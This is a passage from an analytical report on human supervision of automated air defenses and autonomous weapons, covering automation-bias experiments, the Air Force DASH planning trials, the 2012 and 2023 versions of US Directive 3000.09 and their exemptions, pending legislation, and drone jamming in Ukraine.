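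But *Patriot Wars* does not measure how often supervisors miss bad engagements. Hawley admits that specialists can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing. A forecast of the kinds of error could be right whether crews missed one bad engagement in ten or one in a thousand. The 2003 losses also do not separate failures of supervision from other causes, since a person probably approved the shot at the Tornado.

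A vigilant operator can also do harm by stopping correct engagements. An earlier example supposed that Patriot's computer produced four false missile tracks during the 2003 war and that Iraq fired nine real missiles. Suppose an operator stops 90 percent of the wrong engagements and 5 percent of the right ones. On average, the operator would stop three or four false engagements and less than one real one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the operator would still stop three or four false engagements, but would also block the shots at 45 real missiles. Hawley accepts this point, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little could fail in a saturation attack.

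### Experiments on trusting the machine

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Recent experiments have found both, and participants with military backgrounds seem less inclined than the public to defer to the machine.

The experiment closest to air defense is in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictures of aircraft showed friends or enemies. They had seven or ten seconds per picture and went by the shape of the wings and tail. After the cadet's first answer, a supposed AI or human analyst usually offered advice, which was wrong in some randomly chosen trials, and the cadet could change the answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25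 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier trials, where a careful person could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent. Those shares are of all trials with AI advice, including those with correct advice. In Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, the rates for trials with wrong advice are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had gone through extensive testing, switching in 8.5 percent of trials when it had and 4.6 percent when it had not.

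Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of 516 trials, about the same rate as the public, and interpret this as aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust, because the 516 trials seem to include those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier trials each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, so the expected total of easier trials with advice is about 524, close to the 516 reported.

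A supervisor's veto also differs from the cadets' task. The cadets answered first and had to act to adopt the machine's answer. An air defense operator usually sees the computer's label first, and in an automatic mode that label stands if the operator does nothing. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system did not prompt them.

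Holbrook and colleagues found much more deference in two simulated targeting experiments with 558 people. When the AI disagreed with participants' first choices, they reversed them 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other, according to the Houston Herald. The AI's advice was random, and participants' first choices were right about 70 percent of the time.

An Australian study found that AI labels had no detectable effect, in either direction, on cadets' decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners operating a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier, and either shot or held fire. Some clips carried labels of the kind AI software produces, such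 as a box marking an object as a weapon, and some labels were wrong. The cadets seemed to trust their own eyes. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in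 *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

The result is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of how little time those officers had were probably wrong.

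These experiments weaken the assumption that people always defer to machines, but they do not recreate the conditions Hawley describes. The Australian cadets could see the stranger, and the West Point cadets could see the wings. An air defense operator mostly sees a track that the computer has built and has little to check it against.

The experimental machines were also wrong far more often than a working air defense computer is likely to be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for air defense, making the computer more accurate would make its remaining mistakes harder for operators to catch.

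The studies also left out boredom. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian clips total about four minutes, so neither can show what an operator would do at the end of a long, quiet shift.

### Software against planning staffs

Some advocates of automation would drop the supervisor once the machine does better than a person. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said in July 2026 that the military should "let the AI do it" when AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill (Stassis 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The most publicized comparisons of machines with military staff come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these experiments, software companies build planning tools and test them with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

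The 2025 DASH-2 experiment tested software for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Staff using traditional methods produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That makes the software about 400 times as fast per option. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the software's plans would work, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, describes the software as about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the staff's plans also had flaws.

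In DASH-3 that September, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and the software took less than one. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

That comparison favored the machine in several ways, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and used unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally work with. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing so that its software could use them. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is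 for human performance in general. Producing options is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data from the Air Force's May 2026 follow-up also showed much faster decisions. In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another DASH event, after which the research laboratory's lead said that a well-designed team of people and machines frees up an operator's attention. If so, faster planning could help supervision indirectly by leaving operators more time to examine doubtful tracks.

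Software that proposes solutions could overwhelm operators with options. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need almost 17 hours for one company's output. In practice, people would look only at the few solutions the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine their choice.

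None of this measures how well software identifies aircraft. In DASH-2, the planners and the software started from targets that someone had already identified. If they had received the British Tornado's track labeled "anti-radiation missile", the best tool might have produced an excellent plan for shooting it down, and evaluators would have marked the plan as workable. Testing Kendall's condition would require crews and software to sort the same mix of friendly, civilian and hostile tracks, with some IFF sets broken and some tracks false. Software that has improved since 2025 might do well on such a test.

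### Setting the limits beforehand

If a veto is too slow for some engagements, people can still control them through limits they set in advance. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy by the research center CNA, lists 565 questions to ask before giving decisions to a machine. Several groups of questions concern such limits: whether people can adjust the degree of autonomy, how long and over what area the system will operate, and whether people can deactivate it. Stumborg and colleagues suggest that commanders use the questions as a checklist before an operation.

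A speed limit is probably the most useful criterion for allowing automatic fire. Suppose a commander lets a Patriot battery fire automatically only at tracks faster than 1,000 m/s, which is faster than any fighter. The computer then handles ballistic missiles, where an operator had three seconds to spare for a veto, and people approve everything slower. In the earlier example, they had 180 seconds to decide about an aircraft. This works less well for cruise missiles, which fly at the speed of aircraft and may appear late. The illustrative ship had a margin of 73 seconds against one sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s, which is enough for four 15-second checks but not for ten missiles at once.

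Engagement criteria apply to what the radar reports, and the radar may report an object that does not exist. The false track that led to the loss of an F/A-18 in 2003 had the characteristics of a ballistic missile, so a speed criterion would not have stopped that engagement.

Zones closed to automatic fire can protect aircraft that the criteria miss. Suppose a battery covers everything within 60 km, and friendly aircraft use a straight corridor 20 km wide whose near edge passes 40 km from the battery. Closing the corridor would rule out automatic fire in about 11 percent of the area the battery covers. A pilot who strays from the corridor loses that protection, and an enemy who learns the route can send missiles down it. An operator can still approve shots into the corridor manually, but may be too slow to stop a fast missile.

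These limits also go out of date. Stumborg and colleagues include duration and area because a mission that runs too long or spreads too far can invalidate the assessment made at the start. If a friendly flight crosses the defended area every half hour on average, a ten-minute permission for automatic fire will usually end before one arrives, while a six-hour permission will cover about 12 flights. The crew of the Gettysburg mistakenly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so a permission based on that belief would have been wrong from the start.

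Commanders can instead keep the automatic mode off and decide in advance who may switch it on. If a headquarters kept this authority, it would often answer too late against ballistic missiles, as with the Air Force's authority over Patriot shots. The crew therefore has to hold the authority, and must recognize under pressure when an attack has become too heavy for approving shots one at a time. Crews also need to know how each setting changes the effect of the next order, as the standby launchers of 2003 showed.

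Advance control keeps a person responsible for the rule and gives that person time to consult others and foresee the rule's errors. But when the battery fires, nobody has decided that this particular aircraft is hostile. Information that emerges a minute earlier, such as a pilot's radio call, can prevent the engagement only if someone can still veto it.

Commanders could reduce that loss by testing the limits before using them. A military could replay recorded air traffic through the software and count how many friendly flights a proposed setting would have engaged. If it would have engaged four of 41,000 flights, the commander could weigh that number against the missiles the setting would stop. The count would cover only the kinds of traffic and equipment failure in the recordings.

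## What does US policy allow, and what did the 2023 revision change?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 determines which weapons may have an automatic mode and who has to approve them, while commanders choose the limits on that mode. The department issued the directive in November 2012, updated titles and references in 2017, and replaced the whole text in January 2023. It covers the design, testing, fielding and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but not mines, cyber tools or unarmed drones.

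US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, though some news reports have described it as a ban. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to meet a general standard of human judgment. Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions also need approval from top Pentagon officials, called senior review.

### Human judgment without approval of each shot

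Both versions require designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

The standard of appropriate judgment does not require an operator to approve each shot. The directive exempts many operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review. That exemption would be pointless if the standard required approval of every shot, because none of those weapons could meet it.

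In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That phrase usually means that a person selects each target or specific group of targets, which the directive has never required. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode, for example, fires without waiting for permission. The official may have meant only that a person always activates or supervises the weapon.

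Other parts of the standard are more concrete. The interface must show trained operators clearly which actions they perform and which the system performs. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or obtain new input from an operator. For example, a battery permitted to fire automatically for ten minutes should stop after that time unless it receives new input. The weapon must therefore be designed to enforce some of the limits that commanders set in advance, but this does not help if a commander chose a bad limit.

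### Two senior reviews

Senior officials review a system before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The 2012 version gave both decisions to the under secretary for policy, a single under secretary for acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

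Suppose the Army proposed a drone that would search an area for enemy rocket launchers and attack them without human approval. Before development, officials would have to verify that the design keeps the drone within the intended area and time, that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to non-targets such as civilian trucks, and that realistic tests are planned. They would also need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they would look for evidence that the drone has been tested against an enemy who uses countermeasures, that training is adequate, that the interface is readily understandable, and that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

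If the Army later wanted to use the same drone against supply trucks, it would probably have to go through both reviews again. The 2023 text requires new reviews when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. It also defines fielding to include prototypes in operational use, so a service cannot avoid review by labeling a weapon used in a war zone as an experiment.

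The public cannot tell which weapons have passed review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system. Congress gets more information, because the law requires the secretary of defense to report to the congressional defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

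### The exempt categories

The Department of Defense currently exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defense of crewed platforms and of installations with people in them;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
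- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, for example by jamming a radar.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition, testing and legal review. Since 2023, the department's acquisition guidance must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, which gives investigators a record to check later.

The exemption for local defense was written for systems like Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis, and its conditions are fairly narrow. An operator must be able to stop the weapon, and the weapon must be for local defense against materiel targets, to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". Both versions use that last phrase without defining it. The sea-skimming missile at 850 m/s in the earlier example, which left a ship 18 seconds for a decision, is clearly time-critical. An attack drone at 180 km/h, which left more than eight minutes,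 is not, though many arriving together would qualify as a saturation attack. An aircraft that leaves a Patriot crew three minutes could be classified either way.

The condition also binds commanders in the field, who under both versions must not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. On a strict reading, a Patriot battery with automatic fire against ballistic missile raids could not leave that mode on for a lone, slow aircraft. On a loose reading, any aircraft heading for the battery would be time-critical. Commanders who read the term loosely can comply with the directive while automating decisions they had time to make themselves.

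Automatic air defenses have the longest record of accidents among these weapons, yet senior officials do not have to check them for good training and clear displays, which were both at issue in the losses of 1988 and 2003. This exemption leaves the checks to the military services, which must certify that operators have been trained. But the Army ran Patriot's training before 2003 and was slow to change it afterward. The case for the exemption is that air defenses are familiar and have a limited purpose, and that people may die if a ship has to wait years for a better gun.

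### Defending from a distance, and defending machines

The 2012 exemption for local defense covered the "static defense of manned installations" and the "onboard defense of manned platforms". The 2023 version adds networked defense, in which the weapon can be located away from what it protects.

Suppose a destroyer carries a new launcher built to fire automatically at missiles heading for an aircraft carrier several kilometers away. Under the 2012 wording, the launcher would probably have needed senior review because it is not onboard defense of the carrier. The 2023 wording exempts it. The change makes tactical sense because a launcher closer to the missile's path can often shoot earlier than the ship under attack. But the directive sets no maximum distance, and "local" is another term it does not define.

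Networked defense also makes it harder for a crew to shut down a weapon by hand, a safeguard that depends on being beside it. If the weapon is somewhere else, the operator may need a radio link to veto an engagement, and the people the weapon protects may be unable to reach its power switch.

The 2023 revision added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 version exempted only defenses of crewed platforms and installations, so a supervised automatic gun for a robot boat needed senior review. The new exemption requires a materiel target and an operator who can intervene. It omits the words "local defense" and "time-critical or saturation attacks", as does the directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. A gun on a robot boat could therefore fire automatically at a single slow drone, with minutes to spare, and still be exempt.

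This is a larger step than networked defense. The usual argument for automatic fire is that people would die while an operator decided. When the ship has no crew, waiting may mean losing a machine, while firing too soon may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. There are sometimes reasons to accept that risk. An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to notice an attack, its remote operator may see the threat late, and its loss might expose a crewed ship nearby. But those reasons don't hold in all circumstances, and the exemption applies whether or not they do.

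### Does "materiel" include a crewed aircraft?

The 2012 policy exempted supervised defenses from senior review if they selected targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 revision changed this to "materiel targets". Under either wording, an automatic gun that picks out enemy soldiers is not exempt, but the department can still approve one through senior review.

The exemption probably covers crewed aircraft, but the directive does not settle the point. It does not define materiel and instead refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. In ordinary military usage, materiel means equipment, which includes a fighter jet whether or not someone is flying it. The 2012 wording probably gave the same result, because a battery that engages a jet has selected the aircraft and not the pilot. The opposite reading would be awkward for the Pentagon, because a new air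 defense missile that could fire automatically at enemy bombers would then need senior review, although stopping air attacks is an obvious purpose of the exemption.

So the word "materiel" does little to protect aircrew. It also covers only a weapon's intended targets. The computer of the Patriot battery that killed a Navy pilot in 2003 had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, which is a materiel target.

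### The missing sentence about lost links

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. A weapon that behaved otherwise fell outside the exemption and needed senior review. The 2023 text does not contain this sentence.

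One reading is that the Pentagon loosened its policy. The old rule prohibited a weapon from choosing new targets after it lost its communications link, which is when there is the most reason to let a drone act alone. A tester could check compliance by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. The revision removed this rule when jamming was already a serious problem for drones.

The other reading is that the drafters moved the rule elsewhere. For example, an operator might send a drone to hit a particular tank. Jamming cuts the link, the tank has gone, and the software finds another of the same model. The directive now states explicitly that a model of tank is not a "specific target group", so nobody has selected the second tank. If the designers meant the drone to attack it, the drone can operate as an autonomous weapon, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and needs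 senior review unless another exemption applies. The outcome for this drone is the same as under the 2012 version.

The old rule concerned what a weapon would do when its link failed, but the new exemption uses the word "intended", so it depends on whether anyone intends the weapon to work autonomously. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. Suppose a drone's software can choose a new target after link loss, and the manual tells operators to keep that function off. The 2012 wording required the design itself to prevent the behavior, whereas the manual may be enough under the 2023 wording. Commanders who turned the function on in combat without approval would still be breaking the directive, but the drone would already be able to choose new targets.

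For supervised defenses, the directive's glossary partly replaces the old rule. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop engagements "in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A robot boat's gun that kept choosing targets after jamming had cut off its only operator would seem not to meet that definition, and so would lose its exemption. This argument combines two glossary entries, so people building a gun would find it less easily than a plain sentence about lost links.

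The redrafting explanation is therefore convincing for weapons that openly switch to autonomous attack, while the loosening explanation is convincing for weapons that merely could switch. What drones do when they lose their links is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from the war in Ukraine.

### Waivers and legal review

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review. Three details of the clause changed in 2023.

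The 2012 policy said that two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver, which suggests they had to ask jointly. The 2023 revision lets any one of three under secretaries or the vice chairman ask. It also changed the ground for a waiver from "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need". The new wording is arguably broader, since a need to build up stocks before a war might be military without being operational.

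The third change attracted the most suspicion. The 2012 clause let the deputy secretary waive the requirements for senior review "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 clause drops that exception and allows a waiver of everything in the section on senior review, including the legal reviews that officials must see before development and fielding.

But a separate part of the 2023 directive, which the waiver clause does not cover, requires the military services to conduct legal reviews whenever they buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A waiver could remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the legal review was complete, along with the requirement to coordinate it with the Pentagon's general counsel, but the Army or Navy would still need its own lawyers to examine the weapon. The old exception was partly redundant, because the 2012 text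 also required the services to conduct legal reviews. Even so, dropping it removes a second set of lawyers from cases where a weapon is new, controversial and urgently needed.

The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the department has 30 days to do so and must state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It may include a classified annex. Lawmakers would therefore learn of a waiver after the deputy secretary had granted it, possibly when the weapon was already in use.

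### How much changed

The table shows how both versions would treat six newly developed weapons.

| Weapon and use | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that defends its own crewed ship against missiles | Exempt | Exempt |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Senior review | Senior review |
| Supervised launcher that defends a crewed ship from another ship | Probably senior review | Exempt |
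| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against drones | Senior review | Exempt |
| Drone meant to choose new targets after link loss | Senior review | Senior review |
| Drone able to choose new targets after link loss, with doctrine forbidding it | Senior review | Arguably exempt |

In every row where the answer changed, it changed toward exemption, but the requirements for weapons that undergo review mostly became stricter. Only the 2023 version requires officials to consider the risk to things that are not targets, verify that engagements stay within a geographic area, and make sure someone monitors the weapon for changes in its environment. It also requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. A new working group of specialists from across the Pentagon advises the officials who decide.

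Some edits look more significant than they are. "Human operator" became "operator" and "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", but the directive defines an operator as a person. Other edits are subtler. In the 2012 version, testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while in the 2023 version it would provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer text also explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never engaging. That fairly describes the dilemma that the crews of the Vincennes and the Stark faced, but the directive leaves others to decide what level is acceptable.

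According to the Pentagon's announcement, in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the core of the directive "remains unchanged", and the department updated it because technology, the security environment and its own organization had changed. That is accurate for the standard of human judgment, the two reviews and the basic exemption for local defense. It is less accurate for the exact limits of the exemptions, which determine whether senior officials must review a weapon.

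Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticized the revision in February 2023 as an inadequate response. It wants international law that requires meaningful human control and bans weapons that target people. A directive cannot provide either, because it binds only one country's military, which can rewrite it or waive parts of it. The Pentagon's best answer is that it has had written rules on the subject since 2012, and that a treaty takes many years to negotiate and might never include the countries that worry the Pentagon most. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because officials were describing how much the revision changed the policy, while Human Rights Watch was objecting to the original policy.

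### The overdue update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of the directive and ordered annual reviews from then on (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published one, which would leave the 2023 version in force.

The delay is hard for outsiders to interpret. By law, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress would know of a new text before the public did. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, and some of the new rules may be placed there.

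The memorandum does not specify which clauses to change. Its general policy is to speed up the use of AI, and it calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A reviser could take that as a reason to widen the exemptions or drop one of the two reviews. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for their use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervising operator with a veto would meet that definition, and might meet it even if the veto came too late to save the first aircraft.

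Annual review is new for the directive, which went more than a decade between its first version and its first full revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is its first fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But a major weapon usually takes years to develop. If the rules change every year, a weapon could pass its first senior review under one version and face different requirements at the second, and contractors would have to guess which version to design for.

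Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Scharre, led the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that the drafters wrote it to adapt to new technology, and he expressed little worry about another update because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. Patriot's history partly supports that trust, although the US military restricted the automatic mode only after the losses of 2003.

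Relations between the Pentagon and its critics were already poor when the memorandum appeared. Earlier in the year, the department had required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in February and March it took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

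A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by June 26. Gallego (2026) first asks how the new directive will prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations from harming US forces. He also raises a risk that the accident record does not cover. An enemy could provoke a hastily fielded weapon into shooting at an ally's forces or civilians so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego asks whether the Pentagon has assessed this risk and whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

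That scenario is plausible given how past errors happened. In 2003, accidental radar interference produced a false track that misled a Patriot battery, and an enemy who could produce such a track on purpose would not need to hack the battery. A slow update would not by itself prevent such an attack. Testing against deliberate deception would help, and the 2023 version already requires it. The underlying concern in the letter is that a rushed rewrite might shorten those tests. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week, before the deadline for answers.

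The Pentagon has been speeding up ordinary approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A November memo instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a joint task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Components must still complete legal reviews. The article does not connect the memo with Directive 3000.09, but many counter-drone guns could qualify for the directive's local-defense exemption, and those guns would get most of their scrutiny from the ordinary approvals. Requiring officials to account for every refusal, without a matching record of approvals that turned out badly, pushes them toward approving.

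### The Senate's text on human judgment

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules on autonomous weapons into the defense policy bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished drafting on June 10, 2026. The rules largely follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted them. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's support for these weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

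The Senate bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive has similar wording but requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment, which a battery could meet with an inattentive operator at the console. The bill's requirement would be harder to meet, and harder to verify when a log records only that somebody pressed a button.

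The bill also requires that operators be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in or terminate an engagement, and fall back on manual control. The weapons must give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. NOTUS reports that the text does not explain what human judgment would look like, which is consistent with these requirements because they cover the equipment an operator needs but not the time. Phalanx, for example, has a manual override, but an operator may have only seconds to use it.

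Another provision would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the services reported honestly and recorded which mode the system was in, the repository could fill part of the gap in the accident record. But its entries would be of little use to outside researchers if they stayed classified.

The bill's most consequential provision may be the one that would write the existing review process into law. The secretary of defense could then no longer abolish senior review by issuing a new directive, whatever the June memorandum encourages. The bill would also make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, though the same year's budget request proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds.

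Horowitz is relaxed about the directive, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of people in decisions to use force into law. The same bill would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, one of the few uses it prohibits outright instead of regulating.

None of this appears to be law yet. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill on June 4 (Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026)), but the Senate version had not reached the floor by mid-June. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November spending summary by Republican staff, still refers to the policy bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, which suggests that it was not yet law. The two chambers have to agree on a single text before it can go to the president, and negotiators can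 change or drop the provisions on human judgment at that stage.

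## Does jamming in Ukraine push drones to choose their own targets?

In Ukraine, drone pilots usually have time to choose a target, but they may lose the radio connection they need to attack it. The 2012 version of the US directive had an explicit rule about lost connections, but the 2023 version deals with them only indirectly.

Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. CSIS reports that a typical strike takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and other specialists.

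### How a pilot loses the drone

A radio-controlled drone needs one radio link to receive steering commands from its pilot and another to send video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses to receive commands. Defenders tend to place jammers near whatever they want to protect, so as the drone approaches, the noise gets stronger and the pilot's signal gets weaker.

Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance. Suppose a jammer and a pilot's transmitter have equal power and stand 10 km apart. When the drone is 1 km from the jammer and 9 km from the pilot, the jamming it receives is 81 times as strong as the pilot's commands. At 100 m from the jammer, the ratio is almost 10,000. The pilot may still see the drone's video, because the video receiver is far from the jammer, but can no longer steer.

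Terrain can also break the link. By the horizon formula used earlier for ships, an antenna 10 m up loses contact with a drone flying at 2 m after about 19 km over smooth ground, and hills and trees shorten that distance. A drone has to descend to hit a vehicle, so it may lose contact during its final dive.

Without help from software, most drones that lose their link crash or drift off course. One of Molloy's interviewees said an FPV drone flies at 60 km/h. At that speed, the last 500 m takes 30 seconds. A truck moving at 40 km/h travels about 330 m in that time, so a drone that kept its heading would miss.

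### Three ways for software to take over

The mildest remedy for jamming is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks an object on the screen and the software follows it with the drone's camera and steers into it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such attack. The drone's display shows signal loss several times, and at 56 seconds it shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. About six seconds later, the drone locks on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the locked point without further commands.

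Another kind of software searches for a type of target, such as a military truck, and attacks a match. People choose the type and usually the place, but not the particular truck. Software could also decide what counts as a target, with people setting only the area or the mission.

| Software | What people choose | What the software chooses | US category once the link is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The particular object | The path to it | Semi-autonomous |
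| Search by type | The type of target, and usually the place | The particular object | Autonomous, without supervision |
| Attack decision | The area or mission | The object, and whether to attack it | Autonomous, without supervision |

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target, as with a homing missile that nobody can recall. The drone can still hit the wrong truck if the software loses the marked one behind a tree and picks up a similar one when the view clears. In the other two cases, an operator might be able to veto the attack while the link works, but not after it is lost.

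A designer could also program the drone to ask for approval once it finds a possible target. This works only while the link is working, so the designer has to decide whether a drone that gets no answer should attack, land, turn back or destroy itself. If it doesn't attack, the attacker loses only a cheap drone and perhaps a chance to hit the target, so the case for firing without approval is much weaker than it is for Phalanx.

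Searching by type also creates the problem that misled Patriot crews in 2003, when real targets were rare among harmless objects. Suppose a drone flies over an area with one military truck and 30 civilian vehicles, and attacks the first match it finds. Its software recognizes the military truck 90 percent of the time and mistakes each civilian vehicle for a military truck 5 percent of the time. If the drone meets the vehicles in random order, it has a 46 percent chance of hitting the military truck and a 52 percent chance of hitting a civilian one. The same software would do far better near the front, where few civilians drive.

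### What the hit rates measure

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers supply most of the figures on terminal guidance. A Reuters report from autumn 2024, published by The Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, said that automated drones were far more likely to hit in early tests, though few drones then had the technology. Forbes later reported a claimed hit rate of 80 percent for Ukrainian AI drones, but described human pilots as still better in its headline. CSIS's 2025 paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times as likely to succeed.

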